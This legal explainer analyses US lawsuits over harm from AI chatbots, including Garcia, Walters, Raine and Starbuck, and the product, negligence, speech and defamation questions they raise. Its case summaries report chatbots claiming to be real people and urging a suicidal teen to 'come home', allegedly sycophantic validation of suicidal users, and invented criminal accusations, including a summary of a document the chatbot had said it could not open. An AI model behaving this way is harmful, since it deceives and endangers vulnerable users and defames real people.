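# Early US court rulings on harm caused by AI chatbots

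## How a lawsuit over a chatbot can make law

Since 2023, people in the United States have sued the makers of AI chatbots over deaths, delusions and false accusations that they blame on the software. No statute settles who is liable for such harm, so judges apply older rules that courts developed for defective products, negligence and defamation. Each ruling may add to the law on chatbots, but how much it adds depends heavily on which court ruled and how far the case had progressed.

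Three early suits show the range of claims. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in a federal trial court, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had begun talking to fictional characters on Character Technologies' app, Character.AI, at fourteen and later took his own life. The court's order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025) lists claims of defective design, negligence and deceptive trade practices, among others.

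Mark Walters, who hosts a radio show on gun rights, sued OpenAI in 2023 over a summary its chatbot ChatGPT wrote for a journalist. The summary was of a real lawsuit, but it wrongly described Walters as accused of embezzling money. The case went to the Gwinnett County Superior Court, a state trial court in Georgia, and was apparently the first defamation case over a chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025).

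In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court, a state trial court, over the suicide of their sixteen-year-old son, Adam. They say that ChatGPT had become his confidant and that OpenAI could have stopped the dangerous conversations but did not, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

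### Common law and precedent

Common law is law that judges make case by case, unlike statutes, which a legislature passes. A judge takes an existing rule, considers whether the reasons behind it fit the new facts, and usually writes down the answer.

Florida's rule on defective products grew in steps, as the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida recounts. In *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976), the Florida Supreme Court adopted strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. It also let injured bystanders use the rule, because every other state to face that question had done so and the extension did not conflict with the rule's purpose. In 1994 the same court extended the rule to companies that lease out products, since the reasons for making manufacturers and sellers pay applied to them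 too. The ALI Adviser, a website of the American Law Institute, describes this sort of change as "accretional" and explains that judges may prefer one outcome to another but generally have to find support for it in existing law. A judge who wants to hold a chatbot company liable, or to rule in its favor, has to build on existing law in the same way.

Most American court systems have trial courts, intermediate courts of appeal and a highest court, as Georgetown Law's *Which Court is Binding* (2018) explains. If the ruling came from a higher court in the same system, it is binding authority and the next judge must follow it. Other decisions are persuasive authority, which the judge may follow if convinced. Appeals courts also follow their own earlier rulings unless they have a good reason to change course, and disagreeing with a ruling is not enough, according to Georgetown Law's *Which Court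 is Binding* (2025).

A trial court's ruling binds no other court. In *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), the Supreme Court noted that a federal district judge's decision is not binding precedent elsewhere in the district, "or even upon the same judge in a different case". According to Georgetown Law, federal district and circuit rulings do not bind state courts either. So the order in *Garcia* does not bind the judges handling *Raine* in California or other federal judges in Orlando. It also does not bind Florida's state courts, even though the federal judge was applying Florida law to Garcia's claims.

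A persuasive ruling influences later judges through its reasoning, but some rulings give none. In *Walters*, the Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2024) is one page long and doesn't explain why the case can go on. Such orders are common in many state courts, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*, but they give later judges no reasoning to follow. A longer ruling doesn't necessarily carry more weight, because some of it may be side remarks, which lawyers call dicta. *Federal Law, Federal Courts, and Binding and Persuasive Authority* (Schafer, 2018) explains that dicta can only persuade, while a court's holding can bind.

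Judges had very little guidance from higher courts on chatbots. Lawyers for other ChatGPT users gave "a paucity of appellate authority" as one reason for a coordinated proceeding, California's procedure for putting similar lawsuits from several counties before one judge. They argued that separate judges might rule inconsistently. A judge granted the request in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), and the group includes *Raine*. In *Garcia*, the lack of appellate rulings helped the plaintiff. The judge quoted another Florida federal decision in which "the lack of binding authority" was itself a reason not to dismiss a case so early.

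### Restatements

When precedents are few, or scattered across fifty states, judges often turn to a Restatement, an ordered summary of judge-made law on one subject. The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, writes Restatements mainly for courts. The drafters also choose between competing rules. They start from the rule that most courts follow but, according to The ALI Adviser, also consider the trend, how well each rule fits the rest of the law, and which rule is better. If thirty states have adopted one rule and the twenty that considered the issue most recently have adopted another, the drafters may choose the newer rule, as long as they do so openly and explain why.

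A Restatement is privately drafted and has no legal force of its own. Courts give it more weight than other commentary because eminent scholars write it, according to Gonzaga University School of Law's *Restatements*, and a court can also adopt a passage as the law of its state. The Florida Supreme Court did this in *West*, where it took its strict liability rule from section 402A of the second Restatement of Torts (torts are civil wrongs for which a court can order compensation). That rule came to govern part of a lawsuit about a chatbot.

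No Restatement covers AI. When the institute took up the subject in October 2024, Mark Geistfeld, the New York University law professor who leads the work, said there was "not yet a sufficient body of caselaw" to restate (American Law Institute, *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The institute is instead writing Principles, which it addresses mainly to legislatures and agencies but also to courts in areas with little settled law. The project covers bodily injury and property damage but not defamation, so it would be of little use in a case like *Walters*. Its advisers were scheduled to meet about a draft in June 2026 (American Law Institute, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*). A draft becomes the institute's position only after both its council and its members approve it (American Law Institute, 2025).

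### The stages of a civil case

A civil case begins with a complaint. In it, the plaintiff (the person suing) sets out what happened, why the defendant is responsible and what the court should order, usually a payment of money. The court has not decided anything at this point, so the complaint sets no precedent.

The defendant can then make a motion to dismiss (in California, a demurrer), which is an early request to end the case. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they support a legal claim. In *Garcia*, the judge also drew every reasonable inference in the mother's favour and asked whether her claims were plausible, but did not have to accept legal conclusions that the complaint presented as facts. If the motion succeeds, the claim is dismissed, as one of Garcia's was. If it fails, the case continues, but the court has not found anyone liable. No witness has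 testified at this stage, and nobody has had to prove what the chatbot did.

Early rulings that let a lawsuit proceed still encourage other plaintiffs' lawyers to sue. The law professor Eric Goldman expected the *Garcia* order to have this effect, though in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* he also raised the possibility that such early wins offer "false hope" about how the litigation will end. A doubtful ruling can also stand for a long time before a higher court reviews it. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal at once when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, a case page from FIRE, a free-speech group critical of the order.

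The next stage is discovery. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* describes how, before any trial, each side hands over documents and witnesses answer lawyers' questions under oath. The judge no longer has to assume that the complaint's factual claims are true, but does not yet decide who is right. At this stage the judge mostly settles disputes over what each side must produce, and those rulings seldom matter to later cases. The documents themselves may matter a good deal to the current case, since a company's internal test results are otherwise hard for a grieving family to get.

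Once the parties have gathered evidence, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial because no material fact is in real dispute. The judge considers the evidence rather than the allegations, and ends the case if the law clearly favours one side. If the judge denies the request, the dispute goes to trial. *Walters* ended in summary judgment for OpenAI in May 2025. A grant of summary judgment is more useful to later courts than a refusal to dismiss, because the judge has applied the law to evidence and the loser can appeal, but it is still one trial court's decision.

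At trial, the plaintiff must show that the claims are more likely true than false. This standard, called the preponderance of the evidence, is much lower than the one used in criminal trials. The judge explains the law, and the jury, if there is one, decides whether the defendant is responsible and how much it must pay. Because jurors do not write opinions, even a large verdict against a company can add almost nothing to the common law.

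Lawsuits make law mostly on appeal. Appeals judges generally rely on the evidence in the trial court's record and decide whether the trial judge made a legal error. Their decisions can bind the trial courts below them. California's First Appellate District would hear appeals in *Raine* and the cases grouped with it.

Many cases never get that far. The overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial, through a settlement or a judge's order, according to U.S. Courts, and the parties can settle at any stage, even while a jury is deliberating. A settlement ends the case without a ruling on its merits, and often the public never learns the terms. A company that expects to lose on appeal therefore has a reason to settle first, both to limit its costs and to avoid an unfavorable precedent.

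### Negligence, strict liability and a faulty heater

Suppose that the thermostat on a water heater sticks and the water scalds a tenant. She could sue the maker for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. She would have to prove four things:

- **Duty:** the maker owed her reasonable care. In Florida a duty arises when someone's activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others", and selling water heaters plainly does.
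- **Breach:** the maker fell short of that care, say by skipping a test that a careful company would have run.
- **Causation:** the lapse led to the scald. California courts ask whether it was a "substantial factor" in the harm.
- **Damage:** she suffered a real loss, here burns and a hospital bill.

Under strict product liability, she does not have to prove anything about the maker's conduct. She has to prove that the heater was defective and that the defect hurt her, and the maker can still have to pay even if it knew nothing of the defect. The defect may be in a single unit, such as a cracked part, or it may be a design defect, such as the lack of a cut-off for overheating. A third kind of claim is failure to warn, which makes a maker liable for not telling users of a danger that it knew or should have known about.

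In practice, strict liability and negligence overlap. The parents in *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, another suit over a young man's death, argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and also that its risks outweighed its benefits when safer designs were feasible. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) sets out both arguments. The second is close to a negligence claim, which depends on whether OpenAI was careful. Plaintiffs tend to plead both theories and see which survives. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), for example, alleges design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

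Duty carries over fairly well to chatbots, but Florida law does not ordinarily make one person responsible for preventing another's suicide unless the first has taken custody of the second, and a chatbot company does not have custody of its users. The judge in *Garcia* relied instead on the broader rule about foreseeable risk. Breach is harder to determine because a chatbot will discuss almost anything, whereas a heater has one function and a sensible maximum temperature. Geistfeld lists both the general-purpose nature of AI systems and their opaque workings among the features that will strain existing rules.

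Many of these cases may depend on causation. Hot water burns a tenant's skin whatever the tenant believes, but a chatbot's words do harm only through what someone thinks and then does, so a defendant can argue that something else in that person's life caused the harm. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects the negligence and wrongful death claims against OpenAI to depend on this element and on the facts of each case. Damage is easy to show when someone has died. The heater example doesn't apply to false accusations, because defamation has its own rules.

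Scholars disagree about which legal theory courts should mainly rely on. One article summarised in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* defends using negligence, the broadest and most flexible claim in the common law, for the large models that chatbots run on. Many other scholars think opaque systems make carelessness or a defect too hard to prove, so they favour making commercial AI distributors pay without that proof. A third position is that this would substantially raise the cost of compensating victims through insurance. The disagreement seems to depend on how often a plaintiff with full access to a company's records could show what went wrong, and there are few cases so far to judge by.

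Strict liability, unlike negligence, also applies only if a product caused the harm. The heater is clearly a product, but courts have often treated software as a service. *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Dinçer, 2025) likens such a service to a waiter's work and a product to a microwave oven (Dinçer's organisation represents Garcia). Courts have also generally declined to treat words and ideas as products. Section 402A does not settle the matter because it never defines "product" and only gives examples, including a car, a chair and a water heater.

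## Whether a chatbot is a product and whether its output is speech

Chatbot companies have argued both that a chatbot is a service and that its output is speech. The service argument defeats only strict liability claims, since a service provider must still take reasonable care. The speech argument could protect companies far more, because the First Amendment limits the damages courts can award for speech and so could defeat negligence claims as well.

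The third Restatement of Torts defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count if people buy and use them in a similar enough way. A service, meaning work done for a customer, is not a product even when the customer pays for it. The ideas and expression in a book, film or game are distinct from the object that carries them. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), readers fell ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court ruled against them, holding that the physical book was a product but the information in it was not. A chatbot is harder to divide in this way because the same software both writes the words and delivers them.

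### What Garcia alleged

Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered both arguments in her order of 21 May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's account was true.

According to that account, the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, built a chatbot model called LaMDA while working as engineers at Google. Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some employees warned that people might read too much meaning into a model's text. The two men left that November, founded Character Technologies and launched Character.AI about a year later. Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in May 2023. In August 2024, Google licensed the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

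The app's characters stutter, insert noises such as "Uhm" and appear to type their replies, and many insist that they are real people. The app was rated for ages twelve and up until August 2024. Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and these exchanges became romantic and sexual. He also talked to a character that claimed to be a licensed therapist. He quit his basketball team and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. A real therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. He found it days later and exchanged messages with a character that urged him to "come home", and he died soon afterwards.

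### The line between the app and its ideas

In January 2025, Character Technologies asked Conway to dismiss the suit. It argued in part that product liability law does not apply to a service like Character.AI, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Garcia's lawyers replied that the app had some aspects of a service and many aspects of a product.

Because Florida had no definition of a product to apply, Conway looked at how other judges had treated software. They disagreed about whether social media was a product, but two Florida cases helped Garcia. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. A state judge held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea it expressed. In *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), a federal magistrate judge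 took a similar view of the dating app Grindr, whose designers had chosen not to include age detection. Neither case has much weight as precedent. *Brookes* is one trial court's ruling, and the parties in *Grindr* ended their case before the district judge had adopted the magistrate judge's recommendation.

Conway then separated Garcia's allegations about content, which covered the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide, from those about design. The design allegations were that the app had no age checks or way to report problems, that its characters had human mannerisms, and that users could not block indecent material. She held that the app is a product for claims that arise from defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

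This left a difficulty, because the conversations themselves had allegedly harmred Sewell. Conway dealt with it in a sentence, reasoning that the harmful interactions were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". That test is loose because every message a chatbot sends depends on its design, so a lawyer could probably restate most complaints about a chatbot's words as complaints about a missing safeguard. Goldman calls the distinction illusory for much the same reason, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He would have held that intangible things are never products, and he regards design choices as part of the developer's own expression. His objection seems right for chatbots but too broad for software in general, since Lyft's app could distract a driver whatever its text said.

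The claims for negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices also survived. Character Technologies argued that Garcia had not shown that she usually read warnings or restricted her son's access to technology. Conway knew of no authority that required this, and found it enough that Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known its dangers. The deceptive practices claim went ahead because Sewell allegedly believed the characters were real.

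### Google, and the claim that failed

Google told the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI, but Conway allowed two theories of liability against it. Under one, Google could be liable as the maker of a component. A company that supplies a part can be liable if the part was defective, or if the company substantially helped to build it into a product and thereby made the product defective. Publishing technology that someone else later imitates is not enough, but Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to Character.AI, along with computing power that the app could not have existed without.

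Garcia also argued that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim requires both actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help. Conway inferred knowledge from the allegation that Google's staff had studied the dangers of its models. On the question of help, she contrasted Google, which had tailored its cloud services to one customer's needs, with Twitter, which the Supreme Court had refused to hold liable for terrorists' use of a platform open to everyone (*Twitter v. Taamneh*, 2023).

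Goldman worries that the component theory could make any developer that lets others build on its model strictly liable for what they build. The order is narrower, because Conway relied on an unusually close relationship between the two companies, but it still gives developers a reason to be careful about custom work for a partner. Goldman also notes that Google may have fixed the problems its staff identified, a possibility Conway could not consider on a motion to dismiss.

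Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. That claim requires outrageous conduct, which in Florida typically means offensive physical contact, and Sewell dealt with the characters only through a phone or other device. Even if the conduct was outrageous, it was directed at Sewell, and his mother was not present to witness it.

### Why Conway did not treat the output as speech

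Character Technologies relied on its users' rights rather than its own, arguing that they had a First Amendment right to receive the characters' output. People usually cannot assert someone else's rights in court, but Conway allowed the company to do so. She compared it to a beer seller who had challenged a law on behalf of the young men it barred from buying beer (*Craig v. Boren*, 1976).

The company still had to show that the output was speech. It pointed to video games and social media, both of which the Supreme Court had protected. Conway replied that the comparison depended on how Character.AI resembles them, which the company had not explained. The Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music. She concluded that speech must be expressive, and that the company had not shown why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large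 language model) would qualify.

She looked for guidance in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about how social media companies moderate posts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett had written a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result. Barrett reasoned that if a platform writes an algorithm to remove posts that support a particular position, the algorithm merely carries out a human choice to exclude that message. She then asked whether a human being makes any expressive choice when the owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a large language model works out which ones are hateful, but she left that question open.

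Conway thought Character.AI's output "appears more akin to the latter at this stage". She did not say why, though presumably it mattered that nobody at the company had chosen what a character would tell Sewell. She was therefore "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, which is weaker than holding that it is not speech. The First Amendment did not end the case early, but the company could have raised it again at summary judgment, with evidence about how the model worked. No higher court reviewed her reasoning, because she refused on 15 July 2025 to let the company appeal immediately, according to National Law Review, and the parties later settled.

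### The argument that it is speech

FIRE (2025), the free-speech group, attacked Conway's reasoning in a brief supporting the immediate appeal. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Arranging words into an intelligible message is speech, whatever technology does the arranging.
2. The First Amendment protects the whole process of creating, distributing and receiving speech. Otherwise a government could control the tools and would have no need to censor the results.
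3. People supply the expression in a chatbot's output. Developers choose the training material and adjust the model until it responds as they intend, and users steer it with their messages. The rights belong to those people and not to the chatbot.
4. Courts do not generally make speakers pay because someone reacted harmfully to their words. In *Zamora v. CBS* (1979), a federal court in Florida refused to hold broadcasters responsible for violence that a boy had allegedly copied from television.

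If all four premises hold, most or all of Garcia's case fails. FIRE adds that Barrett wrote only for herself, about facts not before the Court, and said only that the answer "might" differ for AI. It also points out that defamation requires a statement, so nobody could sue over a chatbot's false accusations if its output were not speech.

Other critics agree about the first premise. Goldman thinks stringing words together is what speech means, and *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, called the ruling unfortunate. Their argument is stronger on this point. If a chatbot's political essay were not speech, a legislature could forbid chatbots to criticize officials, and Conway's reasoning offers no clear way to protect the essay while leaving Character.AI's dialogue unprotected.

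Plaintiffs would do better to accept that the output is speech and dispute the fourth premise. Character Technologies had many precedents for that premise, as AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* acknowledges, but most concern songs, films, games and broadcasts released to the public. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit over a song that had allegedly led a listener to suicide, because the defendants had not directed the song toward causing anyone's imminent death. A chatbot, by contrast, writes to one person, and its replies depend on what that person has just told it. Courts have also imposed liability for words that create a physical danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court held a radio station liable for a fatal crash after its contest sent listeners racing through city streets. The plaintiffs' argument would still have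 a weakness, because the *McCollum* court also looked for intent, and it is hard to say that anyone at Character Technologies intended anything toward Sewell.

The third premise also creates a problem for the companies, because the more a chatbot's output is the developer's own expression, the harder it is for the developer to disown a particular reply. Goldman suggests that this explains the emphasis on users' rights, which let Character Technologies avoid saying whether it was publishing anything. He was uncomfortable with the result because the user whose right to listen was being invoked had allegedly become addicted. Although the company relied on users' right to receive chatbot output, Garcia (2025), the user's mother, told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* that it had withheld her son's last words from her as trade secrets.

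### *Raine* and the argument that ChatGPT is a service

*Raine*, filed on 26 August 2025, raises the same questions about a general-purpose chatbot. The law firm Anderson Kill groups it with *Garcia* and a Colorado suit, *Peralta v. Character Technologies*, as tests of whether strict product liability can apply to a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations and simulates human interaction.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said he had risk factors before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. These points concern causation, so they matter regardless of whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The referrals are evidence that a safeguard worked, but a jury might ask why the conversations continued after so many of them.

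OpenAI's filings also describe ChatGPT as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If a court agrees, the strict liability claims fail. The question was still unsettled in May 2026, and no ruling on OpenAI's argument has been found in *Raine* or the California suits coordinated with it. A federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a murder-suicide, but the reported dispute was about whether a related state case should go first, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

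The closest guidance from California's state courts concerns social media. In October 2023 a trial judge ruled on coordinated lawsuits by young users and parents against the owners of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The judge held that the platforms are not products, reasoning that they are intangible and that it is hard to weigh a platform's risks against its benefits when its proper function is unclear. They also give each user a different experience, which the judge considered more like a continuing course of conduct than a mass-produced object. The judge added that strict liability developed partly to deal with defects that a maker had not noticed, whereas these companies had allegedly built the harmful features on purpose. The judge found negligence a better fit for that accusation and let the negligence claim proceed. Neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred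 it, because the plaintiffs blamed the platforms' features and not only what other people had posted.

A federal judge in California, hearing similar cases that year, examined the platforms feature by feature and found some features enough like tangible products for product liability claims to continue. Conway's approach in *Garcia* is closer to that judge's.

The state judge's reasoning fits ChatGPT at least as well as it fits Instagram, because ChatGPT writes each reply for one user and its function is even harder to define. OpenAI therefore has a decent chance of winning the service argument in *Raine*, although the 2023 ruling does not bind the judge there. That ruling also rejected claims for negligent design and negligent failure to warn because they assumed a product, and the Raines' original complaint includes both. But winning the argument may help OpenAI less than it hopes, because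 ordinary negligence survived the 2023 ruling and the family could presumably restate their case in those terms. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, so a plaintiff can win on negligence while the product question remains open.

### Age checks, flattery and a single sentence

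One way to apply Conway's distinction is to ask whether the company could fix the alleged defect without anyone deciding what the chatbot may say. A missing age check is the easiest case, because a company can ask for proof of age without changing what the chatbot says. Goldman objects that the First Amendment forbids the government to require age checks online, so an app cannot be defective for lacking one. He wrote before the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites (*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, June 2025). That decision weakens his objection but does not defeat it, since most of what chatbots write is not pornography. Causation may be the bigger problem, because Sewell was fourteen and a check that enforced the app's minimum age rating of twelve would have let him in. Garcia would have needed to show that a careful company would have kept teenagers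 out or given them a safer version.

Flattery is harder to classify as design or speech. The plaintiffs in the ChatGPT cases allege a "sycophantic design", meaning that OpenAI built a system to please and validate its users, including those who were delusional or suicidal. A tendency that appears across many conversations looks like design, and Conway did count human mannerisms as design. But the flattery exists only in the chatbot's words, and a court could hardly require less of it without ruling on how a chatbot should answer. In *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), a federal judge in Illinois rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive. The plaintiffs had argued that the company could fix its features without changing any content. In a passage that FIRE quotes, the judge compared this to forbidding authors to end chapters on cliffhangers. National Law Review also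 notes that developers often cannot trace a reply to specific programming, which makes it difficult to identify the defect or propose a safer design. The claim would be much stronger if internal records showed that OpenAI had measured the flattery, knew how to reduce it and kept it anyway.

A single harmful sentence, such as the last message Sewell received, is expression, so under Conway's distinction it could not support strict liability. A negligence claim based on that sentence alone would face the strongest First Amendment defense, because the claim would depend entirely on what the words meant to the person reading them. Plaintiffs are unlikely to sue on such a narrow basis. They can argue instead that a careful company would have noticed the danger from what the user wrote, and would have ended the conversation or brought in help. A company cannot do this without paying attention to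 content, but the duty arises from the user's danger, not from any idea the chatbot expressed. This is probably the plaintiffs' best argument in *Raine*, and OpenAI answers it directly with evidence of repeated referrals.

The suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University extends the question to harm that a user does to other people. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

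## Who answers for a chatbot's false statements

People who sue over a chatbot's false accusations usually claim defamation. The company behind the chatbot can dispute the elements of that claim. It can also try to invoke Section 230, the 1996 federal law that bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else.

A defamation plaintiff must show that the defendant published a false and damaging statement of fact about the plaintiff. Publishing means communicating the statement to at least one other person, so a private letter can be enough. The plaintiff must also prove fault. A private person usually needs to prove only negligence, but a public figure must prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Actual malice does not require spite, but the plaintiff must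 prove it with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil claims. Finally, the plaintiff must prove damage, although many states presume it for some statements, such as a false accusation of crime.

### What ChatGPT told Riehl

The journalist in *Walters v. OpenAI* was Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun-rights website and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation. On 3 May 2023 the foundation sued Washington State's attorney general, and Riehl wanted a summary of the complaint. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), he first pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation and supplied only a web link, and ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet or read documents. When Riehl entered the link again, it produced a summary anyway, describing embezzlement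 by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation, and at the next attempt it named Mark Walters.

Riehl had the real complaint and had been friends with Walters for more than a decade. He knew that Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and he testified that he "knew something was off". But a footnote in OpenAI's brief acknowledges that he suspected at one point that ChatGPT had found a different lawsuit against Walters in files closed to the public. He looked for reports of one, found nothing, and called the head of the foundation, who told him the story was invented. Riehl never published the accusation. He and Walters entered the same prompts the next day, and it did not reappear.

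### Why Walters lost

Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on 19 May 2025 on three independent grounds, which Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out.

Cason held that the output had no defamatory meaning because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it to state "actual facts" about Walters. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the link, and the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. A notice below the text box also warned that information about people could be inaccurate, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* notes that the reasonable-reader standard allows "time for reflection", which may be why Riehl's early suspicion did not save the claim. Cason added that Riehl had not believed the output, which was enough to defeat the claim under Georgia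 law.

Negligence depended on what a reasonable publisher with ordinary professional skill would have done, and Walters offered no evidence of that. He also did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. Walters argued instead that it was careless to release a chatbot known to invent things. Cason replied that this would impose strict liability, making developers liable for every error "no matter the care" they took.

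Her answer leaves room for the narrower argument that OpenAI neglected a particular precaution. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* describes an outside brief that urged the court to ask whether Walters had identified a design decision that would have prevented the output. One obvious option would have been to make ChatGPT stop after telling a user that it could not open a document. Walters would still have needed evidence that this was feasible.

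Cason found that Walters was a public figure on gun rights, so he had to prove actual malice, not just negligence. Actual malice depends on what people at the company knew, and OpenAI argued that none of its employees had known of the output before Riehl saw it. The same will be true of almost any chatbot's first false statement about someone, since nobody reviews the answers before users read them. Cason also relied on OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and warn users.

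Walters could not show damage either. He conceded in sworn testimony that the output had not harmed him, which rebutted any presumption of harm. Georgia law also barred him from recovering punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

### If the reader had believed it

If Riehl had believed the accusation, Cason could not have relied on his disbelief. Her finding about a reasonable reader would also have been weaker, because it concerned someone with Riehl's experience who had received specific warnings. A newcomer who asked an ordinary question about a stranger would have seen only the general notices. Damages would depend on what the reader did next, such as whether they withdrew a job offer.

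The rulings on fault would stand, because they concern OpenAI's conduct and knowledge. A public figure would still lose without evidence that someone at the company knew of the problem or recklessly ignored it. A private person would have to prove only negligence and so would have a better chance, but would have to hire an expert and identify a precaution the company failed to take. *Walters* is therefore weak authority against a private plaintiff who lost a job and can show how the company could have prevented the error.

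The ruling would matter far more if general disclaimers were enough by themselves, because lawsuits over invented statements would be pointless, as Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. He also worries about Cason's use of industry practice, because a company as large as OpenAI largely sets the standard by which the court judges it. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, doubts that disclaimers will remain effective, because as people come to trust chatbots and use them at work, it becomes harder to assume that a reasonable user would not take an answer as fact.

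AEI defends the result, stressing the specific red flags as well as the standard warnings. That defense is convincing for Riehl, who knew that ChatGPT had not read the document it claimed to summarize. It is less convincing for general notices. Most of the precedents that OpenAI cited involved hedging in the statement itself, such as "we believe", which casts doubt on that claim. Readers cannot tell from a notice under every answer which answers are wrong. Courts should probably treat such a notice as one part of the context, and give it less weight when the answer is detailed and confident.

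### Why *Starbuck* survived

A Delaware judge reached a different result at an earlier stage of a case. On 24 July 2026, the judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a defamation suit by Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and political activist (Adams, 2026).

Starbuck says he first complained in December 2023, when Google's chatbot Bard linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him but later wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He wrote to Google again in July and August 2025, and those letters reached its legal department. His suit covers 22 statements that Google's AI tools made after the letters, between 14 August and 17 October. They included false accusations of rape, a criminal record, and involvement in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Two people approached him about such claims, and one seemed to believe them. Starbuck also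 says that Google's AI generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users.

Google argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damage. Adams did not have to decide whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google assumed, only for this motion, that it can. On publication, Google objected that Starbuck relied on its AI for the number of readers while calling that AI a habitual source of falsehoods. Adams accepted the figure for the time being, because Delaware's standard requires only that success be possible. Garcia had to meet the stricter federal standard, which requires a claim to be plausible.

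The letters were central to the question of actual malice. Adams reasoned that they might have identified the same falsehoods, and that the people responsible for the AI's output might have read them and done nothing. She also declined to disregard the AI's alleged admission that it had a built-in bias against Starbuck. On damage, she found his account of emotional distress sufficient, even under the stricter Tennessee law that Google wanted her to apply.

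Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams noted that Cason had ruled after discovery, with evidence of what Riehl knew and which warnings he had seen. Adams did not have the text of Google's disclaimers or know who had seen them, so she put off deciding what effect they had. Also, unlike Georgia law, Delaware law does not require a plaintiff to prove that any reader believed the statement.

The two results differ mostly because the cases were at different stages. Walters's case also survived a motion to dismiss, in January 2024, although the Gwinnett County Superior Court gave no reasons. But Starbuck also alleges stronger facts. He says that he complained repeatedly, that many people read the false statements and that they caused him distress, whereas Walters sued without first telling OpenAI about the error, the only person who read the statement doubted it, and Walters admitted that he was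 unharmed.

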